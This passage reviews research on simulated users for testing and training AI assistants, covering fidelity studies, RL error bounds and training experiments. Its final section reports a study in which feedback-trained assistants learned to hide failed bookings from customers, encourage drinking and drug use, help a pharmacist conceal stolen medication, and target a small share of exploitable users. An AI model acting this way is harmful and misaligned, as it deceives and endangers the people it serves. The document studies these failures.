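### Whether users react to what the assistant did

A simulated user can complain as often as real people do, but at the wrong moments. This matters for an assistant that learns from user reactions, because it learns from how those reactions differ between replies. Zhou and colleagues' measure of reactions to errors doesn't capture this timing, since it counts signs of frustration anywhere in a conversation, whether or not an error came before them.

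*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a judge model decided whether each real or simulated message pushed back.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after agreement | Difference (points) |
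|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The Claude models wrote replies for only 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations, so their figures are less certain. Opus pushed back about twice as often as people did, but its reactions depended on the assistant's stance at least as much as people's did. Luna pushed back at an overall rate closer to the human one, but it was no more likely to do so when the assistant contradicted it than when the assistant agreed with it.

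Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model considered false, Luna objected 58% of the time, while real users objected 12% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Testing an assistant with such a simulator before release would be misleading about flattery in particular, because the simulator would object to agreement with false beliefs much more often than people would. Training would seem to correct the flattery, even though live users might reward it.

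The size of Luna's gap is uncertain. After a challenge, about a fifth of its messages said that the assistant had misunderstood the request, but roughly half of a sample of these were insistence worded differently. Counting that half as pushback reduces the gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8, and counting all of them removes it. The gap also almost disappeared with one of two other judge models. The finding about false claims depended less on the counting method. Showing Luna real users' replies from similar situations brought its overall rate closer to the human one, but didn't make it more sensitive to the assistant's stance.

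### Agreement on which assistant is better

The most favourable results come from SimulatorArena. After each conversation, participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user with the same assistants, then rate the simulated conversations by the same criteria. They sorted the ratings into 27 groups by assistant and by difficulty level or document type, averaged the ratings in each group, and calculated the rank correlation between the simulated and human averages.

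When the simulator used reasoning but had no profile of the user, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. For maths, the most useful profile described how the person interacted, such as the length of their messages and whether they asked for explanations. For writing, the profile also needed to include the person's background and what they wanted the document to be like.

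Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the real conversations, which helps separate the simulator's two jobs, holding conversations and rating them. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for writing. Replacing the real conversations with simulated ones therefore reduced accuracy slightly in maths but a good deal in writing.

Agreement on single conversations is much weaker, at about 0.4 for the simulator that Naous and colleagues trained. Real people also disagree with each other about single conversations. When two participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 42% of the time, and 56% of the time in maths. If people rate the same task this differently, no simulator can accurately predict one person's rating from the task alone.

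The profiles make this result look better than a developer could expect in practice. GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same real conversation the simulator then had to reproduce, including which concepts the person had struggled with and how they had given feedback. The profile may therefore have told the simulator some of what happened in that conversation, and so some of the reason for its rating. A developer with records of past users could build similar profiles, but would have to use them to predict new conversations.

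### Simulated users fit some groups better than others

A simulator can match the average user while misrepresenting particular groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. Within the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 people. Calibration error here is the average gap, in percentage points, between success rates with simulated and real users across difficulty levels.

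| Group | Age | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | all | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | all | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
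| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The differences between countries could be due to chance. The simulator did not represent the two American groups separately, so it could not have predicted both of their success rates, 50.6% and 39.4%. A developer who relied on it would have overestimated how well the assistant worked for the group with the lowest success rate.

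An accurate average can also hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of success with simulated users, from tasks the assistant never completed to tasks it always completed. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%, almost exactly the success rate with real speakers of Standard American English, even though the typical error at each level was nearly 12 percentage points. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and with 39.0% on those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

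Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, so some tasks had no successes by chance and would have done better if run again. This chance variation can't explain the differences between groups, since the comparison used the same simulated runs for every group.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The assistant was to blame in 49% of the conversations with simulated users and 24% of those with people. The user was to blame in 40% of the simulated conversations and 62% of those with people, who often misunderstood something or did only part of what the instructions asked. A developer working from the simulated failures would focus on the assistant's mistakes and neglect helping confused users.

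### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Such confusion can be dangerous when people seek medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial run at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read a description of symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having them. They then had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, while others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

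The researchers later repeated the trial with GPT-4o as the patient. They instructed it to act as someone with no medical knowledge and to use everyday language. It held ten conversations for each combination of scenario and assistant.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
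| People with an assistant | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an assistant were no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The simulated patients' results did not predict this, and they were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

The simulation also could not show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients' success at choosing an action was 10 points higher, people's was only 2 to 3 points higher on average. Simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to people's.

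People lost information at two points in the transcripts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out something the assistant needed, and only 7 of those users supplied more later. The assistants still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, roughly twice as often as people put one in their final answers. Much of the failure therefore happened after the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition, when people had to pick it out from the other suggestions. Checking only whether simulated patients write realistic messages would miss this second loss.

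Bean and colleagues used a simple role-play prompt and models from 2024. Newer assistants may be better at getting users to describe their symptoms and at giving clear advice. The participants were healthy people imagining an illness. Real patients know their own symptoms better, but they may be frightened or in pain.

### Why some studies are more favourable

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked simulators to do different things.

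| Study | Task | What the simulator knew | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | maths tutoring, writing | the task and a profile of the real user | order of average ratings | fairly good |
| Zhou and colleagues | customer service | the task | behaviour, success rates, ratings | too easy, too generous |
| Seshadri and colleagues | customer service | the task | success rates by group | uneven |
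| Mehri and colleagues | coding, writing | a summary of the user's goal | spread of behaviour | far from real users |
| Bean and colleagues | medical advice | the symptoms | the user's final decision | poor |

If simulated users make every assistant look 15 points better, the ranking stays the same and the rank correlation is perfect, but each assistant's estimated success is 15 points too high. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each tested only one assistant with real people, so their results can't show whether simulated users would have ranked several correctly. Simulated users may well be too easy on every assistant and still be good at identifying the best one.

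The correlation also depends on how different the assistants are. The nine in SimulatorArena ranged from GPT-4o to the small Phi-3 models, and in the writing task people rated all of them about the same except the two Phi-3 models. Successive updates of one product usually differ much less. A correlation of 0.7 in SimulatorArena is therefore weak evidence that simulated users would have detected the problem with an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025.

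The tasks also differ in how much depends on the user. Dou and colleagues' simulator had a profile describing how a particular person explained things and reacted. To match real people, Bean and colleagues' simulated patients had to leave out symptoms, misread advice and choose badly in the same ways, but their instructions didn't describe how people do this.

Balog and Zhai recommend using simulation to narrow many candidate systems to a few, then testing those with people. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest running the human test on a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the systems' ranking stays the same. The human test need not be expensive. In SimulatorArena, conversations with people cost $5 to $7 each and simulated ones about 10 cents, so a test with 500 human conversations would cost around $3,000.

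## Training against simulated users and what carries over to people

Comparing messages and ratings shows how closely simulated users resemble real ones, but a developer training an assistant on simulated users also needs to know whether people will find the trained assistant better. Experiments with people have had mixed results, and RL theory gives reason to expect larger problems in long conversations than in short ones.

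### One round of training

Suh and colleagues trained their assistants in rounds of 320 simulated conversations. Each round works as follows.

1. The program draws 64 real conversations from WildChat. It takes a one-line summary of what each user wanted and, in most versions, the user's first message.
2. The assistant replies, and the simulator, which can see the summary, writes the next user message. They continue until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges. The program runs five conversations from each starting point.
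3. Two judge models score every conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores is the reward.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for the five conversations that started the same way.
5. Training makes the replies in above-average conversations more probable and those in below-average ones less probable.

If five conversations about a cover letter score 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9, training favours the replies in the last two because they scored above the average of 6.6. All five conversations need the same kind of simulated user. Otherwise, an impatient user could lower the score of replies that were as good as the rest.

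About 300 training rounds took three days on eight graphics processors and used roughly 100,000 conversations. Human conversations in SimulatorArena cost $5 or more each, so the same training with paid participants would cost at least half a million dollars.

### Learning the simulator's quirks

The reward depends partly on what the simulated user writes. If simulated users patiently answer every question and never lose track of a long reply, an assistant loses little reward by asking ten questions or writing long replies. Training strengthens any habit that raises the reward, and nothing in the training loop shows whether real people would put up with it.

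Role-played users are also predictable, so the assistant practises only a narrow range of conversations. Suh and colleagues cite a similar result from Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Programs trained alongside other learning programs can settle on conventions that human players don't know. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues found that a program trained with a model of human play could cooperate with people.

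### How errors grow over a conversation

A standard result in RL theory, the simulation lemma, limits how far an assistant's value in simulation can be from its value with real users. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its usual form. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor *γ* makes each exchange count *γ* times as much as the one before. The value *V* of an assistant is the discounted total of its rewards, on average. Suppose that in every situation

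- the simulated reward is off by at most *ε*_R, and
- the probabilities of the possible next messages are off by at most *ε*_T, adding up the differences for all messages (the L1 error).

Then

|*V*_real − *V*_simulated| ≤ *ε*_R / (1 − *γ*) + *γε*_T / (2(1 − *γ*)²).

With *γ* = 0.8, *ε*_R = 0.05 and *ε*_T = 0.2, the bound is 0.25 + 2.00 = 2.25, and the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. An assistant with a value of 4 in simulation might therefore have a value of only 1.75 with people.

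An L1 error of 0.2 is fairly small. It could mean that real users object to a reply 30% of the time and simulated users 20%, with both accepting it otherwise. Yet these errors in the simulated users' messages contribute eight times as much to the bound as errors in reward, because a wrong message can change the rest of the conversation, while a wrong reward affects only the exchange in which it occurs.

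The bound is pessimistic, partly because its usual proof counts some errors more than once. The proof lets another tenth of the probability go wrong at every exchange, including probability that has already gone wrong. After ten exchanges, it treats simulated and real conversations as having nothing in common, although at least 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the probability still overlaps. Lobel and Parr remove the double counting and get

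|*V*_real − *V*_simulated| ≤ 1/(1 − *γ*) − (1 − *ε*_R) / (1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*_T/2)),

which is 1.61 in the example. They also construct a case that reaches this limit exactly, so no lower bound can hold in general. In that case, one wrong step turns a conversation that would have earned the full reward at every exchange into one that earns nothing from then on. Most real conversations can recover from a misunderstanding.

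Both formulas also assume that the largest error could occur in every situation. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that uses the average error over the situations the learner reaches in simulation. A simulator can be inaccurate in situations that rarely arise without raising this average much.

The lemma still shows how quickly the possible error grows with conversation length. A discount factor of *γ* is equivalent to conversations that last 1/(1 − *γ*) exchanges on average, and the highest possible value is also 1/(1 − *γ*). The table uses the same simulator throughout and changes only the length.

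| Discount factor | Average length and highest value | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Lobel and Parr's bound as share of highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.50 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39.00 | 13.45 | 67% |

A simulator that is good enough for two exchanges may be of little use for twenty. With twenty exchanges, the usual bound is uninformative because it exceeds the highest possible value.

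Training adds a further problem because the lemma compares one assistant in two settings, whereas training searches for the assistant that does best in simulation. Lobel and Parr show that this assistant can fall short of the best possible one by up to twice the bound, or 3.21 in the example, because the simulation may score the best assistant too low and the selected one too high. The search also favours assistants that score too high in simulation. As the assistant changes, it may reach situations that were rare before, where the simulator is likely to be least accurate.

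Developers can't easily calculate the bound for their own simulators. They would need the probability of every possible next message in each conversation, but they see only the one the real user wrote.

### One assistant, four simulators

Suh and colleagues measured the effect on people directly. They kept the initial assistant, the judges, the scoring rules and the training method the same and varied only the simulator. All four simulators used the same model with 14 billion parameters:

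- plain role-play, in which the model wrote every user message
- role-play that began with a real user's first message
- role-play with a real first message and a varied persona, such as someone impatient or someone who makes many typing errors
- a model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, also starting from a real first message.

The main assistant had 3 billion parameters. The 283 participants each chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. They saw replies from two unnamed versions of the assistant side by side, picked one, and continued from it for at least five exchanges.

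| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The "untrained" model was already an ordinary assistant but had not gone through this round of training. Training with plain role-play raised the assistant's score with the role-played users from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked it no better than before. Participants often found the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator more personal and more aware of context. They tended to choose the other assistants when they wanted something short or in a strict format.

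The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 WildChat conversations kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and three judge models not used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. This test needed few enough resources that the researchers could include every simulator and several sizes.

| Simulator used in training | Parameters | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
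|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 14 billion | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play, real first message | 14 billion | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play, real first message and personas | 14 billion | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Same, newer model | 14 billion | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Same, newer model | 32 billion | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 7 billion | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 14 billion | 61.5% | 68.4% |
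| Fine-tuned | 32 billion | 64.8% | 75.0% |

A larger or newer role-played simulator made no clear difference. The two smaller fine-tuned simulators did about equally well, and the largest did clearly better. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model playing a user writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns people's habits more accurately.

The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. In maths and coding, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Success there depends mainly on solving the problem, which practice with realistic users doesn't teach.

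Participants never tried the assistants trained with the better role-played simulators. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 63.9% of comparisons against the one trained with plain role-play, but only 58.5% against the one whose simulator had real first messages and personas. People would therefore probably have preferred it to the latter less often than the 57.3% measured in the study.

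These results also warrant caution because the assistants had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the human study covered only writing tasks in English. Suh and colleagues trained each version once, so their confidence intervals don't account for random variation between training runs, though an even smaller assistant gave the same ranking on WildBench. WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator's training data also come from the same collection of conversations, which may have helped that simulator.

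The experiment supports using realistic simulated messages. Its most important limit for learning from user reactions is that the rewards came from judge models that knew the user's goal, so it did not test whether an assistant trained on simulated thumbs ratings or complaints would please real people.

### Swapping the simulators

Suh and colleagues then tested every assistant with every simulator. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100. Each column is an assistant, named after the simulator it trained with, and each row is a simulated user it was tested with. Some simulated users are easier than others, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

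| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Plain role-play | Real first message | First message and personas | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play, first message and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
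| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

One assistant was trained with plain role-played users and another with a fine-tuned user simulator. In tests, the first did practically as well as the second with role-played users but was almost 10 points behind with fine-tuned ones. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did best with a second fine-tuned simulator, which was built from later conversations with other assistants and was not used to train any of the assistants tested.

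When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell in later exchanges. They fell faster for the assistant trained with role-play than for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, so the gap between them widened. With a role-played user, the gap hardly changed with conversation length. The widening fits the simulation lemma, which implies that errors can build up over a conversation. In the human study, too, the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator tended to rise as the conversation went on.

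In the table, the assistant trained with plain role-play scored about 12 points above the untrained one even with the two fine-tuned simulators, which were not used in its training, yet people saw no improvement. The judges from training also scored these tests, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. On WildBench, which used different judges, the share of requirements it met was only 2.5 percentage points higher than before training. The tasks also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a developer who changes the simulated user for a test should probably change the judges as well.

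### CollabLLM: a role-played simulator that helped

An earlier experiment had a better result with role-play. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, wanted an assistant to ask about unclear requests instead of guessing. Most training scores each reply by itself, and a question scores badly because it hasn't solved anything yet. Wu and colleagues scored a reply by what it led to. GPT-4o-mini played the user and continued the conversation for a few exchanges, usually two, and the reward for the whole conversation was

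*R* = task success − min(*λ* × length, 1) + engagement.

Task success is scored by comparing the result with a known solution or document, *λ* sets the penalty for length, and a judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A reply's reward is the average of *R* over its simulated continuations.

The researchers then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained version. Compared with the original model, the trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with the trained version than with the instructed one, which often asked unnecessary questions.

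Suh and colleagues adapted their role-play instructions from this study, so it's surprising that their role-play training achieved nothing with people. The rewards may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues rewarded engagement and short conversations directly, and even an overly cooperative simulated user can teach an assistant that asking what someone wants leads to a better document. The studies also differed in the length of the simulated continuations, the size of the assistant and how people gave their opinions. Wu and colleagues tried only one simulator with participants, so their result doesn't show whether a more realistic one would have helped more.

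In one test with both ambiguous and clear questions, the trained assistant also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Because the simulated users answered every question, training may have done too little to discourage unnecessary ones, despite the penalty for length.

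### AMIE: from simulated patients to a clinic

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's medical assistant AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) practised on simulated patients. The model used web searches to invent a patient with a given disease, then played both the patient and the doctor. Another copy, which was given the diagnosis, criticized the doctor, and the doctor used the criticism to improve the conversation. The improved conversations were used to train a new version of AMIE, which repeated the process. Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

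The published version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, compares AMIE with primary care doctors in 159 text consultations with actors playing patients. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the actors worked from written cases, as the simulated patients did, and AMIE had also trained on about 89,000 transcripts of real medical visits, so the result can't show how much the simulated patients contributed. They were instructed to answer the doctor's questions honestly, which leaves out the trouble Bean and colleagues' participants had working out which symptoms to mention.

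*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested AMIE with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic, who chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment while a doctor watched. Its suggestions included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation.

This study is weak evidence that training on simulated patients works, because the version in the clinic was a general Gemini model with detailed instructions and no medical fine-tuning. The researchers had used simulated patients only to refine those instructions. The study also excluded emergencies and mental health complaints, and required participants to use a computer and have English as their main language. It does suggest that a developer can use simulated people to improve an assistant's instructions, without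 changing the model, and then test the assistant safely under close supervision.

### Virtual Taobao: simulated shoppers

The most direct precedent for learning from user reactions comes from online shopping. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) trained a search engine for Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, on simulated customers. They used about 400 million records of real searches to build one model that generates customers and another that predicts what each customer does with a page of results. The customer can buy something, turn the page or leave. The search engine gets a reward of 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else.

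A powerful learning method could do well in this simulation and poorly in the real shop. The simulation was more accurate when the search engine behaved as it had in the records, but an engine that stays close to its old behaviour can't improve much. As a compromise, Shi and colleagues reduced the reward for unusually large settings of the engine:

*r*′ = *r* / (1 + *ρ* × max(‖*a*‖ − *μ*, 0)),

where ‖*a*‖ is the size of the settings. With their values of *ρ* = 1 and *μ* = 0.01, settings of size 1.01 halve the reward. In the real shop, the engine trained with this penalty always outsold the one trained without it. Customers bought something on 10.1% of its result pages, against 9.6% and 9.8% for two engines trained directly on the records, and revenue rose by more than 2%.

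So an improvement learned from simulated reactions carried over to real customers. But the task was much easier than conversation, because a shopper who can do only three things is easier to predict than someone writing a message. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes Virtual Taobao because the search engine's choices don't affect what the simulated customer does in the next round. That gives errors much less chance to build up, but it also means the simulation can't show whether a change gradually drives customers away.

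### Reducing the gap

Robotics engineers vary friction and appearance in their simulations so that a robot doesn't rely on one setting. Varying simulated users follows the same idea, but the evidence for doing it with personas is modest. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, adding personas to role-play with real first messages raised the share of WildBench requirements met from 56.6% to 57.7%, which could be chance. The assistant did score about two points higher with both fine-tuned simulators. Starting from real first messages instead of invented ones raised the WildBench score more, by 3 percentage points.

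A developer can also train several simulators separately and use them as an ensemble. If three simulators estimate the chance of a complaint at 10%, 15% and 60%, the conversation has probably moved beyond their training data, and the program could end it there or give its reward less weight. Suh and colleagues suggest simulators that track their own uncertainty in this way, but didn't test them. An ensemble is least useful when its simulators behave alike, as many did in Mehri and colleagues' comparison.

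Testing with a simulator kept out of training has better support. In Suh and colleagues' table, the fine-tuned simulators ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, except for the gain over the untrained assistant that people didn't notice. The test simulator should differ in kind from the one used in training. The assistant trained on plain role-play trailed the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator by about 5 points when tested with the other role-played users, and by about 10 points when tested with fine-tuned users. The test simulator also must not be used to make decisions about training, because if a developer repeatedly keeps whichever version scores best with it, the assistant will gradually adapt to that simulator too.

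Another remedy is to start from a real conversation and simulate only the next few exchanges. With an L1 error of 0.2, simulated and real conversations still overlap by at least 81% after two simulated messages, but the guaranteed overlap falls to 35% after ten. However, training on short continuations can't reward a question whose benefit comes after the continuation ends. Wu and colleagues compared continuations of one, two and three exchanges and found that longer ones generally worked better, but they chose two to save computing. Because they used simulated users for the comparison, it shows the benefit of looking further ahead but not the full harm from the simulator's errors.

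In the shortest version of this training, Suh and colleagues simulated no user messages. They gave an assistant real conversations up to a user's message, had it write the next reply, and had the judges score that reply. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of the requirements, against 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and the two were about equal in direct comparisons. WildBench favours this method because it also tests a single reply to a recorded conversation. In full conversations with the five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 1 to 2 points higher. No human study here compared the two assistants, so the advantage of simulating users over training on recorded conversations remains small and uncertain.

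Finally, a developer can retrain the simulator as the assistant changes. Shi and colleagues tested how quickly their simulation went out of date by building new versions from customer data collected a day, a week and a month later. The search engine's advantage over random settings shrank with time. When they built the simulation by copying past customers' actions, the engine did worse than random settings after a month. The decline may be slower in conversation. The assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' first fine-tuned simulator kept its lead with the second, whose data came from a later period and different assistants.

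Retraining needs new messages from people, because a simulator and an assistant that adapt only to each other may develop conventions that people don't share, as the programs playing Overcooked did. Suh and colleagues therefore suggest alternating long periods of simulation with occasional collection of human conversations. Each collection would expose some people to a partly trained assistant, so the developer would still need a way to collect the conversations safely.

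## Using simulated users to find harmful habits before release

The experiments in the previous section used simulated users to produce a better assistant. A developer can also run the whole learning process on simulated users just to see what it teaches, then discard the resulting assistant. For this purpose, the simulated users must include people whose reactions could teach the assistant harmful habits, such as someone who gives a thumbs up when told that one more drink won't hurt. They don't have to resemble the average customer.

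### Four services with exploitable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested training on user feedback in four simulated services. They call users "gameable" if an assistant can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public 8-billion-parameter model that had already received safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and each conversation lasted one or two exchanges. One round of training had five steps.

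1. The current assistant talks to simulated users in 160 opening situations per environment.
2. A language model, told what the user wants, predicts how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program ranks the conversations by rating. The top sixteenth count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, which makes ten of each from 160 conversations. The rest go unrated.
4. An update makes the replies in the thumbs-up conversations more probable and those in the thumbs-down conversations less probable.
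5. The updated assistant starts the next round.

Williams and colleagues updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs ratings because it learns from individual replies labelled good or bad rather than from comparisons between two replies. They repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, since a developer would probably release that one.

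| Service | What the user brings | What earned high ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | support for giving in to it | to encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | a request for a ticket, after the booking tool has failed out of the user's sight | no mention of an error | to claim the booking had worked, to talk the user out of the trip, or to ask for more details as if nothing had failed |
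| Advice | doubts about trying something risky for the first time | the user going ahead, which the simulation made enjoyable | to leave out the risks |
| Politics | a question that reveals the user's views | agreement with those views | to agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for approval to take medication from work and sell it. The trained assistant called this a temporary loan and advised closely monitoring the inventory so nobody would notice.

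Before this training, the assistant behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful habits appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also developed them. Llama did too when the researchers trained it only on the best-rated conversations, though more slowly and less reliably. The habits therefore don't seem to be specific to KTO or to one model.

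### Why 2% of users can be enough

Not everyone who asks for help with drinking will reward encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user in the therapy chat. The assistant saw notes on each user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when the assistant encouraged them to drink. The notes on the others described independent people, who gave high ratings when it told them not to.

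Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. In a similar run with 10% gameable users, the researchers tried two versions of a patient who was three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. The assistant told him to take a small hit when the notes described him as taking the chatbot's words as absolute truth, but urged him to stay off the drug when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

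A small minority is enough because misbehaving with a few people costs nothing with the rest, provided that the assistant can tell them apart. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by 3 points with gameable users and lowers it by 3 with others. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone the harmful reply changes the average rating by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88 points.

Giving the harmful reply only to gameable users raises the average by just 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, but the reward includes no penalty to offset that gain. KTO here also learns from the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings rather than from the average, so a harmful reply that delights one gameable user can become a training example even if such replies are rare.

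The argument depends on how well the assistant can recognize gameable users. If *P* is the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the assistant can see, and the harmful reply gains *g* points with gameable users and loses *l* with others, it pays when

*P* × *g* > (1 − *P*) × *l*.

With equal gains and losses, *P* has to be above 50%. If only 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise *P* above 50%, so a small minority has some protection when the clue is weak. The clue doesn't need any meaningful connection to being gameable. When the researchers made favourite colour the only difference, so that gameable users liked red and the others blue, the assistant learned to target the people who liked red. It did so faster than it had learned to target gullible people, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made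 it more careful.

In another variation, the two kinds of user had identical notes and opening messages, so the assistant could only tell them apart by talking to them, and it made more mistakes. When half of the users were gameable, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of conversations with other users. Such mistakes make the habit easier to spot because ordinary users and testers also run into it. An assistant that remembers its users well is a bigger problem because it can behave well with nearly everyone who might report it.

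### What safety data, filters and standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the habits. One was to mix safety data into every round, drawn from public collections of examples that people had compared for harmlessness. This did not help much in the therapy chat, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem. In the booking service, the filtered assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked, but it learned to steer people away from booking. This is harder to catch because customers may never realize that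 the assistant talked them out of a trip, whereas they find out about a failed booking when they turn up without a ticket.

The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice services, it missed subtle steering, even though its instructions for the booking service said that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive. In the therapy and politics services, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that remained was enough to make the assistant harmful. If users consistently prefer the slightly more indulgent of two acceptable replies, training can strengthen that tendency until the assistant's replies are harmful, even if no single example looked wrong.

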